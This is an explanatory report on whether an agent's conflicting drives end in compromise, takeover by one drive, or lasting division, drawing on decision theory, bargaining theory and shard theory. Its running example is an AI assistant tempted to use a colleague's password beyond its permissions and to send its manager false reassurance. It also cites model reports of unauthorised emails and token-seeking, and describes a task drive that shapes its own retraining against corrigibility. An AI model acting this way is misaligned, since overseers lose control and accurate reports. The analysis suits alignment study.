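# How internal conflict ends in capable agents: compromise, takeover by one drive, or lasting division

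## What it means for an agent to have conflicting drives

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs and aims. A person is an agent, and so is a neural network trained on data and feedback to act on a user's behalf. Different parts of either may push it towards different outcomes, and theorists disagree about how such conflicts end as the agent becomes more capable.

An AI assistant that manages files for a small company might be asked by the office manager at 11:30 to copy last year's invoices into the auditors' folder by noon. The assistant's account doesn't have permission to write to that folder. While looking for the cause of the error, it finds a colleague's password in a settings file, and the password would give it access. Its drive to finish the task favours using the password. Its drive to stay within its permissions favours stopping to ask for access, which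 will probably take until the afternoon. Its drive to please the manager, who has already written twice, favours sending a reassuring message that everything is under control.

Developers have seen roughly this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the model's safety report, describes a rise in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though it puts the model's overall rate of misbehaviour about level with its predecessor's. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as saying that in rare instances the model sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and that in internal pilot use it aggressively sought authentication tokens, which prove an account's identity. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) traces a similar risk to persistence, since a model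 that keeps working on a hard problem has more chances to do something nobody wanted.

These reports describe behavior, which alone does not prove that a model contains several drives. The closest thing to a visible conflict is "answer thrashing", Anthropic's term in the passage NDTV quoted. During training, the model reasoned its way to one answer on a math or science question and then decided to output another. Two competing drives could cause this, but so could a single faulty process.

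### Drives and their influence

In this report, a drive is any part of an agent that pushes its behaviour towards some outcomes. It can be as broad as a wish for justice or as narrow as a tendency to close every bracket in code, and it need not involve feeling or awareness.

Whether a drive exists and how much it matters are separate questions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training does to AI systems, defines the influence of a "cognitive pattern" (any computation inside an AI that affects its actions) as the degree to which the pattern is counterfactually responsible for what the AI does. This means how much the probabilities of the AI's actions would change, and across how many contexts, if the pattern were absent. Suppose the assistant uses a stray password in 2 cases out of 100, but would use it in 60 out of 100 without its drive to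 respect permissions. The drive has a great deal of influence in those cases. If it makes no difference when the assistant drafts letters or sorts photographs, its influence over the whole agent is still modest.

When two drives favour the same action, removing either one leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so an observer would learn almost nothing about which drive matters from a month of routine copying. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that different motivations can produce identical behaviour in training and radically different results afterwards. Its example is reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. An AI that aims at the score itself may look for inventive new ways to get it as they become available. An AI with a collection of habits, such as writing in the expected test answers or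 flattering the user, is unlikely to generalise to strategies nobody has seen before.

### Subagents and shards

One of the two main views of a drive is that it is a subagent, which theorists model as an agent in its own right, with goals, beliefs and the ability to bargain. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) treats a person as a committee whose members each rank the options and must all agree before anything changes. On this view, the assistant would have one member for finishing tasks and another for permissions, and they could strike a deal that lets the assistant try any route open to its own account as long as it doesn't touch the password.

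Shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started, explains drives in terms of computations. Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whichever computations led to a reward. A shard is a computation that past reinforcement has shaped and that influences decisions in certain contexts. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby tastes sugar, which strengthens whatever computations got the juice into its mouth, and later the sight of a juice bottle sets off the same behaviour. Another shard inclines the baby towards interesting adults, and the baby may go back and forth between the adult and the bottle.

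A simple shard of this kind makes bids to the agent's planner, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind, and it makes the bids that have led to juice before. The sharpest difference between the pictures is that a subagent searches for plans and can think of a move nobody has tried, whereas a simple shard does not search and would find such a move only by accident. This difference becomes less clear as shards grow. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) argues that large shards acquire richer models of the world and come to negotiate with each other. On his account, most people avoid heroin, although it would act powerfully on their reward circuitry, because their present drives can foresee the drive it would create and steer away while they can still block it.

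Either picture can be a description of behaviour or a claim about mechanism, and much confusion comes from mixing up the two. Wentworth proves that an agent with a finite set of options and no circular preferences always acts as if it were a committee of this sort. The theorem does not establish whether the agent has separate parts inside. Wentworth also bets that a full scan of a human brain would show something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to a single one, which is a claim about mechanism. *The behavioral selection model* treats motivations purely as a way to predict outputs from inputs. Udell identifies shards with subcircuits of a neural network, so in principle a researcher could find one and switch it off. This is harder in practice because shard theory, at least in its early form, gave neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for identifying one.

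### Rankings, gaps and waste

Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices fit together, addresses what the drives might settle on. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Numbers that record only the order of preference don't capture the agent's attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how preferences over lotteries can supply this information. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and that Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam seems exactly as good to you as Bangkok for certain, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The lottery's expected utility is this sum of each prize's utility multiplied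 by its probability.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 exactly which preferences over lotteries a utility function can represent in this way. There are four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them as good as the other, or better.
- Transitivity: if Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
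- Continuity: if Bangkok ranks between the other two, some mixture of chances of Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good as Bangkok.
- Independence: if Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then replacing Amsterdam with Bangkok as one prize in a lottery never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other prize.

An agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences meet all four conditions. Coherence here means the degree to which an agent's choices fit one such ranking. The scale is arbitrary, so setting Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would represent the same preferences. The encyclopedia notes that, for this reason, one person's utilities can't be compared with another's without further assumptions, and the same presumably applies to two drives in one agent. Any ranking that combines the drives therefore needs a way to convert one drive's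 utilities into the other's.

The usual argument for the axioms is that breaking them is wasteful. Suppose an agent would swap A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C and would pay a dollar to swap C for A. If it makes the three trades in turn, it ends up with A again and a dollar less. This is a dominated strategy, one that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences than another available option. Here, the better option was to refuse every trade.

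Completeness is the most contested of the four. An agent has incomplete preferences when it leaves some pairs of options unranked without counting them as equally good. Wentworth's example is a diner who keeps whichever pizza they already have, pepperoni or mushroom. An indifferent diner would accept a free swap and gladly swap for a small bribe, but this one refuses free swaps in both directions and may refuse the bribe too. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in such gaps. Economists who define preference as whatever the agent chooses cannot identify a gap from a single choice, since the agent always ends up with something. An observer has to offer the same pair twice, with the agent starting from a different option each time.

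Incomplete preferences can still lead to a bad outcome when they come from parts that can each veto a change. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), two friends share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. They have mushroom, and the only swaps on offer are mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, and David would veto the second, so they eat mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. This outcome is Pareto inefficient, meaning that an available alternative would make someone better off and no one worse off. If each had promised to waive his veto, they would have had pepperoni, and Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents have a standing incentive to make such contracts. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the problem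 is the short-sighted rule of vetoing swap by swap, not incompleteness itself.

### Three predictions

Suppose an observer follows the office assistant through several years of updates and growing responsibilities. From time to time she repeats the invoice case with one detail changed, such as how long a request for access would take, how much harm a borrowed password could do, whether anyone would find out, or how the manager words the message.

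If the drives reach a compromise, they combine several of their goals into a single ranking of outcomes, a compromise utility function, which the whole agent then maximizes. The observer sees early irregularities fade as the assistant comes to trade delay against risk at one steady rate, whatever the wording of the message. Every goal in the mixture still affects its choices. The assistant uses the password when the delay is long enough and the breach harmless enough, but goes back to asking if the possible harm rises a little.

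Under capture, one drive gains nearly all the influence. The drive most likely to win is a consequentialist one, which chooses actions by predicting their effects on the world, including on its own future influence. Shard theorists have a similar account, in which shards that plan end up in control. The assistant's choices become orderly here too, but a single goal explains them. If the drive to finish tasks has won, the assistant asks for access when a breach might prevent it from doing later work, and takes the password when nobody would find out. Harm to the company affects its choices only to the extent that the harm interferes with finishing tasks.

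In a stable division, several drives keep separate influence indefinitely. Without agreed rules between them, the wording of a request continues to affect which drive prevails. A mention of security policy brings out the drive to respect permissions, and a desperate plea brings out the drive to please. With agreed rules, the assistant's conduct can look consistent. The drive to respect permissions might govern decisions about accounts, while the drive to finish tasks governs the choice of methods. This resembles coalitional agency, a proposal on which parts cooperate while keeping their own goals. But no single rate of trade-off between the drives' goals explains all the assistant's choices. For some pairs of options, it keeps whichever it already has, even if the other is slightly improved.

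These signs can mislead. A compromise that gives one drive 98% of the weight is hard to tell from capture, since the two differ only in degree. A drive with nearly complete control may also act for years as its rivals would, because doing so keeps the assistant in use. And observing an agent at one moment can't show that a division will last indefinitely.

A drive that loses influence does not have to disappear. Udell describes a person whose other drives keep a drinking habit in check by avoiding bars, until one day a drink is within reach and the habit takes over. Until then the habit directly changes few of the person's actions, but it remains intact. In other cases the loss may be permanent. *The behavioral selection model* raises the possibility that propensities an AI never exercises in training atrophy. So one outcome may lead to another. A divided agent may bargain and reach a compromise,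 one drive may later take over if it can rewrite the terms, and a dormant drive may return in new surroundings. The follow-up essay predicts that AI motivations will keep changing during deployment, particularly once systems have better memory and more control over their own learning.

The predictions differ on the effects of reflection, training and capability. Reflection is an agent's examination of its own drives, together with any self-modification that follows. It might reveal compromises the drives had missed, help the most far-sighted drive remove its rivals, or lead the agent to endorse having several drives. The follow-up essay allows that reflection could be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Training may favour a single general-purpose drive or a patchwork of drives that does well enough on the training tasks. As for capability, both compromise and takeover by one drive imply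 that more capable agents will behave more coherently, while lasting division does not require this. Evidence of rising coherence would therefore count against lasting division, but it could not show whether the drives had compromised or one had taken over.

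## First prediction: the drives bargain into one utility function

The argument for compromise is that drives that can only block one another miss opportunities that would benefit them all. Drives with enough foresight therefore have a reason to make deals, and once they have made every worthwhile deal, the agent acts on a single ranking of outcomes. John Wentworth defended this argument in 2023, four years after defending the opposite view, and his reasons for changing his mind show which assumptions the argument depends on.

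### Why a committee seemed stable

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that evolution and market competition tend to weed out agents that lose resources by trading in circles, but he saw no such pressure against agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their present position. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No ranking of the two cities fits both preferences, but they become consistent if "New York by way of Washington" and "New York by way of Philadelphia" count as separate states. The traveller can't swap one of these states for the other, and so has no preference between them. A committee whose members each hold a veto likewise has no preference between some pairs of states.

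Wentworth's main example was financial markets. It is very hard to extract a sure profit from an efficient market, yet a market has no utility function over the goods in it, because its choices depend on who owns what. Suppose a market consists of Alice, who mostly wants peppers, and Bob, who mostly wants mushrooms, and an outsider offers a crate of mushrooms for a crate of peppers. Even with the same total stock of goods, the market turns the offer down if Alice owns nearly everything and accepts it if Bob does. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, a single imaginary trader whose preferences match those of the whole market. Wentworth concluded that a person could likewise have several internal parts that negotiate indefinitely without merging, and still not be open to exploitation.

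### Sure losses and sure gains

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, argued against this conclusion in a discussion with Wentworth that he later wrote up as a dialogue. He agreed that vetoes protect a group from sure losses, but objected that they also make the group refuse sure gains.

Suppose the market receives two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first, and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Bob would have as many mushrooms as before and Alice would have two more peppers. She could give one to Bob, and each would be a pepper better off. Soares argued that traders who want peppers, and who are clever enough to see this, will find a way to make this deal.

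They also don't need side payments. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two offers the market gets. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes any offer that costs them money, neither gains anything, but if they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499,999.50.

Wentworth pointed out that a theorem in economics supports him, because it shows that a group of agents does not in general behave like one agent. Soares replied that the usual reading of the theorem uses the wrong set of outcomes. A group of competent traders would have a utility function over allocations, which specify who gets what, rather than over total peppers and mushrooms. It could then value 25,000 extra peppers for Alice differently from the same number for Bob. Similarly, the office assistant's compromise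 utility function would rank full descriptions of what happened, including whose password the assistant used and how long the manager waited, rather than just whether the files were copied. This would let every drive's concerns count.

Wentworth replied that many systems never learn to do this. The pancreas and the thalamus don't strike private deals over the body's energy supply, and participants in real financial markets coordinate badly. Soares agreed that this describes existing systems, many of which are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. He attributed the difference to competence, and said he expected that AI systems powerful enough to matter most for safety would not pass up free resources. The prediction of compromise therefore applies to capable drives and hardly at all to a simple shard, which cannot foresee a deal or keep to one.

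### The pizza contract

The exchange persuaded Wentworth, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell incorporated Soares's objection into the example of the two friends sharing a pizza. The friends get a few chances to swap it for another with a random topping, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
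| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As before, John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each swap would take 1 point from the person who vetoes it and give the other person 2.

In 30 of 100 hypothetical runs of this situation, the friends hold a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy. In 60, they hold anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. In the other 10, no disputed offer comes up. With both vetoes in force, the friends never trade.

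The obvious deal is for both friends to give up their vetoes. John would then lose 30 points on the anchovy swaps and gain 120 on the pepperoni swaps, for a net gain of 90. David would gain 60 on the anchovy swaps and lose 60 on the pepperoni swaps, so he has no reason to agree. If pepperoni offers were any more common, the deal would leave him worse off.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making part of the contract random. John always accepts anchovy in place of mushroom, but David accepts pepperoni in place of anchovy only half the time. All 30 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the number of anchovy pizzas stays at 60. John loses 30 points from the first change and gains 60 from the second, while David gains 60 from the first and loses 30 from the second. Each ends up 30 points ahead, because the net effect is to turn 30 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni,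 which both wanted from the start.

The friends toss the coin when they sign, so the terms are settled before any offer arrives. If the toss obliges David to give up his veto, the pair has one complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked, but both now rank above mushroom and below sausage. A utility function can describe this too, by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same number, so either way the two friends now act as one agent with one utility function.

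### Why only a utility function survives

The same trick works whenever preferences are what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete, meaning that there are three options, A, B and C, such that the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the pizza case, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. No utility function can represent this pattern. If "no preference" meant equal utility, A and B would both have the same utility as C, which contradicts the preference for B over A.

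To improve on such preferences, the agent adds a preference for C over A with some probability, and a preference for B over C with some other probability. The first makes C more common and the second makes it rarer. Both effects vary continuously with the probabilities, so some combination leaves C exactly as common as before. In the pizza case, giving up both vetoes cuts anchovy from 60 to 30, while giving up only John's raises it to 90. If John always gives up his veto and David does so half the time, anchovy stays at 60. The net effect is a shift from A to B, which the agent already preferred to A.

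If an agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can describe them. The proof groups together options between which the agent has no preference. Suppose the agent prefers x to y, and x′ is in the same group as x. If the agent had no preference between x′ and y, then x, y and x′ would form the strongly incomplete pattern, so it must prefer one to the other. It can't prefer y to x′, because it would then also prefer x to x′, which is in the same group. So it prefers x′ to y. Similar reasoning applies to the options in y's group, so the agent prefers every option in x's group to every option in y's. The groups can therefore be numbered from worst to best, and each option's utility can be its group's number.

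Together, the two results mean that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences always has an improving contract available, and that once no such contract remains, its preferences amount to a utility function.

The condition is easier to meet than it looks. If a small improvement to one of two options doesn't close the preference gap between them, then the two options and the improved version form the strongly incomplete pattern. A lasting division of the kind described earlier would contain many such gaps.

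Wentworth and Lorell also see a test of the argument in economics. Most economists believe that real markets have no representative agent. If so, Wentworth and Lorell suggest, traders are missing out on gains, and a third party could arrange the missing contracts for a profit. But arranging the contracts might cost more than it brings in. Similarly, drives might have to spend more time and attention finding out each other's terms than an agreement is worth.

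### What a merged utility function looks like

The contract argument leaves open which utility function the agent ends up with. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that narrows the possibilities. It assumes that several parts each maximise expected utility, that the whole does too, and that all of them agree on the probabilities. It also assumes that the whole respects the parts' unanimous judgements: it is indifferent between two lotteries if every part is, and it prefers one lottery if some part prefers it and no part objects. The whole's utility must then be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, with positive weights:

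U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

One can add a constant, but it makes no difference to any choice.

The whole is indifferent whenever all the parts are, so its expected utility for a lottery can depend only on the parts' expected utilities for that lottery. If a fair coin chooses between two lotteries, each part's expected utility for the toss is the average of its expected utilities for the two lotteries. The same holds for the whole, since it also maximises expected utility. The rule that combines the parts' expected utilities into the whole's must therefore preserve averages, which means it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

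The theorem assumes that the whole already has a utility function, so it can show only what the drives will merge into if they merge, not whether they will. It also does not specify the weights, which can settle every disagreement between the drives. The following table keeps John's weight at 1 and varies David's.

| David's weight | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
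| 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 1.75 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |

The pair acts on John's ranking when David's weight is below 0.5 and on David's when it is above 2. The pair's ranking differs from both only between these values. Pepperoni ranks above mushroom at every weight because that is the only preference the friends share.

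Giving both friends a weight of 1 isn't neutral either, because the scale of each one's utilities is arbitrary. If all of John's utilities were ten times as large, the equal-weight totals would be 21 for mushroom, 32 for pepperoni and 13 for anchovy, which is the order John prefers.

### How the drives might settle the weights

Bargaining theory offers a way to fix the exchange rate between one drive's points and another's. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash described a bargaining problem by the set of deals available and what each side gets if they fail to agree. He then set four conditions for a reasonable solution. It should leave no available gain unused, treat the two sides alike when their situations are alike, and not depend on the scales of their utilities. It should also stay the same if deals the sides would not have chosen anyway are removed. The only solution that meets all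 four conditions is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

In the pizza case, let John always accept anchovy, and let q be the probability that David accepts pepperoni. Over 100 runs, John gains 120q − 30 points and David gains 60 − 60q, so both gain when q is between 1/4 and 1. Nash's rule picks the q that maximizes the product (120q − 30)(60 − 60q), which is 5/8. John then gains 45 points and David 22.5. Wentworth and Lorell's coin toss, with q = 1/2, gives each of them 30 points. That is more equal only if a point of John's is worth the same as a point of David's, which their preferences don't establish. Nash's rule would still give 5/8 if John's utilities were ten times as large.

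Soares similarly held that how agents combine depends on what each considers fair, as well as on their utility functions. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. He suggested that a natural fair point gives each player a utility halfway between their best and worst deals. This doesn't depend on scale either. In the pizza case, John's gain from an acceptable deal can range from 0 to 90 and David's from 0 to 45, so the halfway point again gives them 45 and 22.5. The two rules agree here because the efficient deals lie on a straight line. If the deals lay on a curve, the rules could disagree, and two drives with different ideas of fairness might not reach a deal at all.

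At Nash's solution, David's weight in the corresponding sum is twice John's. But at that weight, anchovy and pepperoni tie on 7 points each, so an agent that maximised the sum would have no reason to accept pepperoni at the agreed rate of 5/8 rather than any other. Critics of weighted sums stress this difficulty, using an example about dividing a cake.

The outcome also depends on what each side would get without a deal. Suppose David could secure 30 points on his own, while John would get nothing. Nash's rule then gives David 37.5 points and John 15, and David accepts pepperoni only three times in eight. A drive's weight in the combined utility function likewise depends on what it could get without a deal. If one drive could run the agent almost unaided when there was no deal, it would get most of the weight, and the compromise would be hard to tell from a takeover.

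### What could prevent the deal

*Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as an intuitive sketch and lists several problems with it. The most awkward is that the two friends think about all the offers to come when they sign the contract, but consider only whether the new pizza is better than the old one when an offer comes. People with that much foresight would presumably use it while trading too.

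Wentworth and Lorell suggest two solutions. One is that something other than the agent does the planning. A designer might set a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, as might evolution or stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal settings step by step to reduce its errors. The drives then don't bargain, and the pressure towards a single utility function comes from outside the agent.

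The other is to make the friends far-sighted throughout. They then value a pizza for trading as well as for eating. If the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians who will trade sausage for mushroom, the friends should want a mushroom pizza even though neither likes mushroom much. Its trading value falls as the time left to trade runs out, and changes if they learn there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A fixed ranking of toppings can't reflect these changes, so the contract has to be a policy for what to do as circumstances change. Wentworth and Lorell expect the argument to carry over, but do not prove it.

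Differing beliefs can prevent a deal altogether. Suppose David expects 60 pepperoni offers in 100 runs, but John expects only 10. David gains only if he gives up his veto less often than John gives up his. By John's estimate, John would then lose 30 points for every 20 or fewer he got back, so no choice of probabilities suits both of them. They could also bet on their disagreement. David, who is confident that pepperoni offers will come, could promise John a concession elsewhere if they don't. Differing beliefs cause the same problem for Harsanyi's theorem, because a single weighted sum generally cannot match all the unanimous judgements of parts that disagree about probabilities. If the drives within one agent draw on the same memory and predictions, they would have less to disagree about than two traders do.

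Bargaining can also break down. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every trade that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidises it, because each side has a reason to misstate its valuation. Drives in one agent might be less able than strangers to hide their valuations from each other. But a drive might not have an accurate estimate of its own valuations, and a deal that later versions of the agent can undo is worth less to every party.

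Some swaps are also impossible. In the discussion below the post, one reader imagined a contract between two people who would both rather live than die. It might require John to die so that David can live, on the understanding that they would swap back later, but nobody can reverse a death. Wentworth replied that when an offer has zero chance of arising, completing the preferences makes the agent neither worse nor better off. The argument then shows only that merging would be harmless, not that the drives have an incentive to merge. A drive that gave way in an irreversible decision could be in a similar position, because it could expect no later swap.

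### Avoiding waste without filling the gaps

These caveats all concern whether the drives can reach a deal. Elliott Thornley objects that the waste comes from vetoing swaps one at a time, which implies that an agent may not need a deal.

His alternative, which he calls Caprice after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if another available sequence does at least as well by each of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose any of the remaining sequences. Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The rule excludes keeping the mushroom, because pepperoni is better by both John's and David's standards. So the agent takes the anchovy, and may then stop or go on to pepperoni. Either way, it doesn't end up with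 a pizza that is worse by both standards than another it could have had, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that the rule also works with probabilities. Suppose the agent can take the anchovy now, and there is a 60% chance that someone will then offer pepperoni. Swapping now and accepting pepperoni if it is offered has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 by John's standards and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 by David's. Keeping the mushroom gives 2 by John's standards and 1 by David's, so the rule requires the swap. If the chance is only 40%, John's figure for swapping falls to 1.8, and the agent may swap or keep the mushroom. An agent that doesn't foresee the offers may miss out on pepperoni, but Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have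 won. Since the agent doesn't know what it has missed, the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Thornley also challenged the idea that an outside designer would always do better by filling the gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent has no preference between A and B. Half the time, choosing A means missing out on an improved A, and the other half, choosing B means missing out on an improved B. The agent can't tell which situation it is in. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5, so a firm preference for A or B wouldn't reduce it. If A is the wrong choice 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces the chance to 40%. To reduce it further, the designer would have to give the agent some foresight, and an agent with foresight can use Caprice.

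Philosophers had already proposed rules for agents with gaps in their preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, but does require that they never form a circle in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. His rule, Strong Maximality, discards every option that the agent likes less than another available one, then any option that the agent considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, instead considers all the coherent ways of completing an agent's preferences and derives a rule that resists a related argument about exploitation.

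Sami Petersen extended Bradley's rule to sequences of choices in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his version, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now, rules out any that another of them beat at an earlier stage, and chooses any of the rest. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. One of his proofs covers agents that make a fresh plan at every step, provided that the probabilities of events don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them. Another covers agents that work backwards from their own predicted later choices, and doesn't need that condition. He thinks Wentworth and Lorell were wrong to assume that the agent looks one step ahead and treats whatever it has as the default. Without that assumption, an agent can avoid waste and still lack a utility function.

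Wentworth answered that Petersen's rule makes the agent complete its preferences at the beginning. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen compared this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay.

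The pizza numbers support Wentworth on the behaviour of an agent following a single plan. Of all the policies the friends could adopt for the 100 runs, the ones that no other policy beats by both friends' standards are those in which at least one of them always gives up his veto. Each of these policies maximises some weighted sum of John's and David's utilities, so an observer who watched an agent carry out one of them could explain everything it did with a compromise utility function.

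The difference shows up across separate decisions. In Petersen's example, an agent chooses among A, an improved A, and B, where A and B are unranked. It picks B or the improved A, but never the plain A. In a separate decision among the improved A, B, and an improved B, it picks either of the improved options. If the agent considered B and the improved A equally good, as an observer might infer from the first decision, it would have to pick the improved B every time in the second, but it sometimes picks the improved A. To detect the difference, the observer therefore needs many separate choices, perhaps from many copies of the same system.

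Repeated choices could still remove the gaps. Petersen gives a conceptual argument, but not a proof, that this does not happen if the agent knows the structure of its future choices. For agents that face choices they had never considered, he proves limits on how far the process can go. Suppose the options fall into five classes, with a clear ranking inside each class and none between classes. The agent may learn to choose only the best option in each class, but it will always have five options left to choose freely among.

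Thornley concedes a serious limitation in his own position. An agent that prefers x to y will usually resist losing that preference, because without it the agent might choose y. An agent with no preference between x and y has no such reason to resist acquiring one. This matters to Thornley because he hopes to use such missing preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down. His objection removes one pressure towards a single utility function, but it doesn't protect a divided agent against others, such as further training.

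His rule, Caprice, also suits an agent that merely has gaps in its preferences better than one made up of two subagents. It allows the agent to adopt any policy that no other policy beats. That includes the policy that is best for David, which leaves John 30 points worse off than with no deal, and the one that is best for John, which leaves David 60 points worse off. An agent with gaps has no objection to either, but two subagents would object because each could lose heavily through an arbitrary choice. If a fair coin decided between these two policies, John could expect to gain 45 points and David nothing, whereas Nash's contract gives John the same 45 and David 22.5. So if the drives are subagents that can foresee the choice, they still have a reason to bargain before the agent makes it.

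## Second prediction: one far-sighted drive takes over

A bargain works only if every drive can look ahead. In most agents, some drives probably look much further ahead than others, and shard theorists expect these to take control. The forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists "Agentic shards will seize power" among the theory's nine main theses. An agentic shard is a drive that has a specific goal and pursues it strategically in every context. Other shards may be little more than reflexes. According to the thesis, competition favours agentic shards that seek influence, and the other shards slowly lose theirs.

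### How a planning drive gains on a reflex

Imagine a woman who buys sweets whenever she walks past a certain shop, but whose drive to stay healthy can plan ahead. Outside the shop, the habit usually wins. The health drive does better by acting earlier, when she chooses her route home. If she takes another street, the habit isn't triggered, so no reward strengthens it, and any satisfaction she gets from the walk strengthens the planning. The habit can't counter this because it includes no prediction of how her choice of street affects how many sweets she eats.

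A toy model shows how this effect accumulates. Suppose each drive has a strength s, and the probability that she acts on it is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over both drives. If the habit has a strength of 2 and the health drive a strength of 1, she acts on the habit 73% of the time. Suppose each detour adds 0.1 to the health drive and leaves the habit at 2. After 10 detours the two drives are equally strong. After 30 she would act on the habit 12% of the time, and after 50 less than 2%. The habit stays intact, like the drinking habit in Udell's example.

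A planning drive has more ways to do this in the office assistant. Suppose the assistant's drive to finish tasks can plan, while its drive to respect permissions is a reflex triggered by "access denied" errors. The assistant keeps notes between sessions, and its developers sometimes retrain it on records of successful jobs. The drive to finish tasks can influence which situations arise by having the assistant request broad access on a quiet day, so that the error never appears. It can build a habit by leaving a note that tells later sessions to run the month-end job with an administrator's script. It can also affect retraining, since the sessions in which it prevailed may become the training examples. The reflex loses its influence without the two drives ever coming into conflict.

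If the drive to finish tasks covers next year's tasks as well as today's, it gives the assistant a reason to make sure it will still care about finishing tasks next year. This reason does not depend on valuing power for its own sake. The same is true of almost any goal that extends far into the future.

Thomas Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022) applies this reasoning to drives that designers want to keep. The plan is to train an AI system to let humans modify it, a property called corrigibility, and then scale it up to superhuman intelligence. Kwa and David Udell spent an hour looking for ways the plan could fail. One condition they listed for success is that scaling must not end with a few shards eliminating the others and gaining complete control.

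Kwa describes several ways a corrigibility shard could fail. If it responds only to certain observations, it may stop working where those observations don't occur. For example, a permission reflex tied to the words "access denied" would do nothing in a system that reports the same problem as a number. If the shard has a goal but doesn't prevent changes to it, other shards will overwrite the goal. And if training limits the intelligence of corrigibility shards while shards with other goals keep getting smarter, the corrigibility shards will eventually lose influence.

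Kwa doubts, however, that competition between self-preserving shards fully explains how values form. He traces his own concern for animals to several causes. It was a high-status view in his culture, and abstract thinking had led him to see animal suffering as similar to human suffering, which he already cared about. He also wanted moral clarity, so he went vegan for a month and decided that the version of himself without associations between animals and food had better moral intuitions. This doesn't look like one shard outcompeting another. If capable AI systems form values through a similar mix of causes, the most strategic drive might not win.

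### Planning in the open

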